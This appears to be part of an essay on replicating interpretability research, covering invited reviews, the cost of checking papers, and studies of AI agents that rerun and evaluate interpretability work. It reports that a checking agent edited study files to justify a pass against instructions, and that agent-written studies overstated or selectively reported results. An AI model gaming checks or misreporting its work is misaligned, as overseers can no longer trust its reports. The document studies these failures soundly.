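Researchers can only replicate findings on models they can obtain. For closed models, outsiders depend on the company, and Anthropic has begun to involve them earlier. Neel Nanda says at the start of *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that Anthropic asked for a public review. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe several rounds of exchanges in May and June, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Peer review also changes papers, but readers rarely see the reviews. Here they could compare the objections with the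 final text. Because the company still chose the reviewers and ran every experiment on Claude, invited commentary usefully supplements independent replication but can't replace it.

### What debunking costs

Checking other people's work takes time that researchers could spend on their own. Lan and colleagues observe that such "cleaning work" brings little prestige, and hope public portfolios of reviews and replications would help researchers' careers. But these portfolios could reward the number of reviews and replications as easily as their quality.

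One of the people behind Second Look estimated that a junior researcher could judge how solid a safety paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year. A researcher who had tried to build on one such paper replied that the work had taken far longer. Writing up a failure fairly also takes longer than finding it, because the critic has to rule out mistakes in the replication. Another researcher warned against confusing misleading papers with fragile ones, whose results are real but depend on details nobody wrote down.

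Payment can introduce a bias as well. In the same discussion, a reader offered $250 for a good-faith replication attempt and another $250 if the original result failed to replicate, so a refutation would pay twice as much as a confirmation. Paying the same for both would remove the incentive to find fault.

A deeper complaint is that refuting a claim takes effort but leaves the field knowing no more about the network than before. This is true of some disputes, such as the one over the subspace illusion, in which the two sides agreed on most of the measurements and spent much of their effort on what to call them. But in the dispute over permutation networks, criticism led to an account that explained more than either of the two before it.

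Even a purely negative result can save work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding has a 20% chance of being false and that ten teams will each spend 200 hours building on it. The expected waste is 0.2 × 10 × 200 = 400 hours, so a check that reliably catches a false finding saves time on average, whether it takes 25 hours or 100. If only one team will use the finding, the expected waste is 40 hours, and the 100-hour check takes more time than it saves. Replicators should therefore start with results that many people plan to use.

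### Agents that rerun the code

AI agents could greatly reduce the work of checking studies, and they also produce many of the studies that need checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system based on Anthropic's Claude Code that runs a study's code as well as reading its report. It uses pass-or-fail checklists to judge whether the conclusions fit the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they extend to new models or data.

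They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Agents had written 20 of these, half replicating published work and half answering open questions. The other 10 were code repositories from human researchers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects with at least one failure in reproducibility | Over 90% |
| Projects with at least one failure in coherence | 80% |
| Average failure rate on checks that the code runs properly | 60% |
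| Average failure rate on consistency checks | 27.3% |
| Human-identified problems that MechEvalAgent also found | 67 of 87 |
| Further problems that only MechEvalAgent reported | 51 |

Some of the problems were serious. One agent studying the indirect object task concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. Another reported how well a circuit matched the model's scores without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. One human repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in the paper. Other failures were trivial, such as errors that an agent had fixed a few lines later.

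The headline failure rates also depend on how failures are counted. MechEvalAgent marks an item as failed if any of three runs fails it. If each run wrongly failed 5% of sound items at random, then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of sound items would fail. A flawless project with ten such items would have a 79% chance of at least one failure. These false failures can't fully explain the headline rates, because the human judges found nearly three problems per project themselves.

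Bai and colleagues report over 80% agreement with human experts. As with Lin and Liu's coders, some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two judges who each failed 27% of items at random would agree about 60% of the time, so 80% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.5. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one judged each project. The same people rated MechEvalAgent's reports above 4.7 out of 5, which is some evidence that the 51 extra problems are real, but no outsider has confirmed them.

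The best evidence for running code comes from comparing MechEvalAgent with two weaker versions, one that read only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because they marked too many items as failed. MechEvalAgent was also faster than the experts, who needed an average of 2.2 hours per project. It usually took less than half an hour for agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

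The checker also needs supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted its access to files and tracked every change. They also found 20 problems that only the humans had noticed, including a result from one translation task that an agent had presented as an average over several tasks. They conclude that a failed check points to something specific to fix, but that passing doesn't guarantee good research.

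### Scoring agents against published explanations

MechEvalAgent checks whether a study's code supports its report. Developers of interpretability agents also want to know whether the agents' explanations are right. The obvious test is to give an agent a problem that people have already solved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on six published circuits. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in a circuit, designed experiments on each one and described what each component did. A second model, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the roles in the original paper.

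The agent did fairly well by this measure. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit, it listed the classes of heads, their positions in the network and their roles without running anything. It had evidently learned the published answer in training. This was easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology and still made mistakes. On other tasks, it could guess a plausible algorithm from the prompts alone.

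To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed their results with shuffled ones, in the proportion

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

The agent's accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. Noise should hardly affect an agent that is only remembering the answer, so memory can't fully explain its performance. Below 0.7, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent relied on memory or because it could still detect the pattern through the noise.

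The published answers were not always reliable either. One paper had called a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper. The choice of answer key also matters. For the indirect object circuit, Haklay and colleagues used 18 heads in six classes, while the original paper has 26 in seven.

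The scores also don't measure how an agent reached its answer. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one pass scored about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments. The extra experiments may have added little, or the scoring may not have counted what they added.

Other developers also test their systems against published work. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present a system of agents that propose, run and verify interpretability experiments. They measure its reliability partly by having it reproduce 16 existing papers. The system can consult a database of 13,000 studies. If that database or the underlying model's training data includes the papers to be reproduced, the agents may already have access to the expected results.

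Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change is used as the distance between the heads, and a good explanation should group together heads that are close. Each head's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33.

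Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five tasks tested. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, which is clearly better but still means that the groups are not very distinct. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the agent's higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the published one, but there was almost no such relationship on the same task in Pythia-160M.

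An agent can pass the test from memory only if the grouping it remembers fits the model's behaviour. But the test checks only which heads belong together, so an agent that swapped the descriptions of two groups would get the same score.
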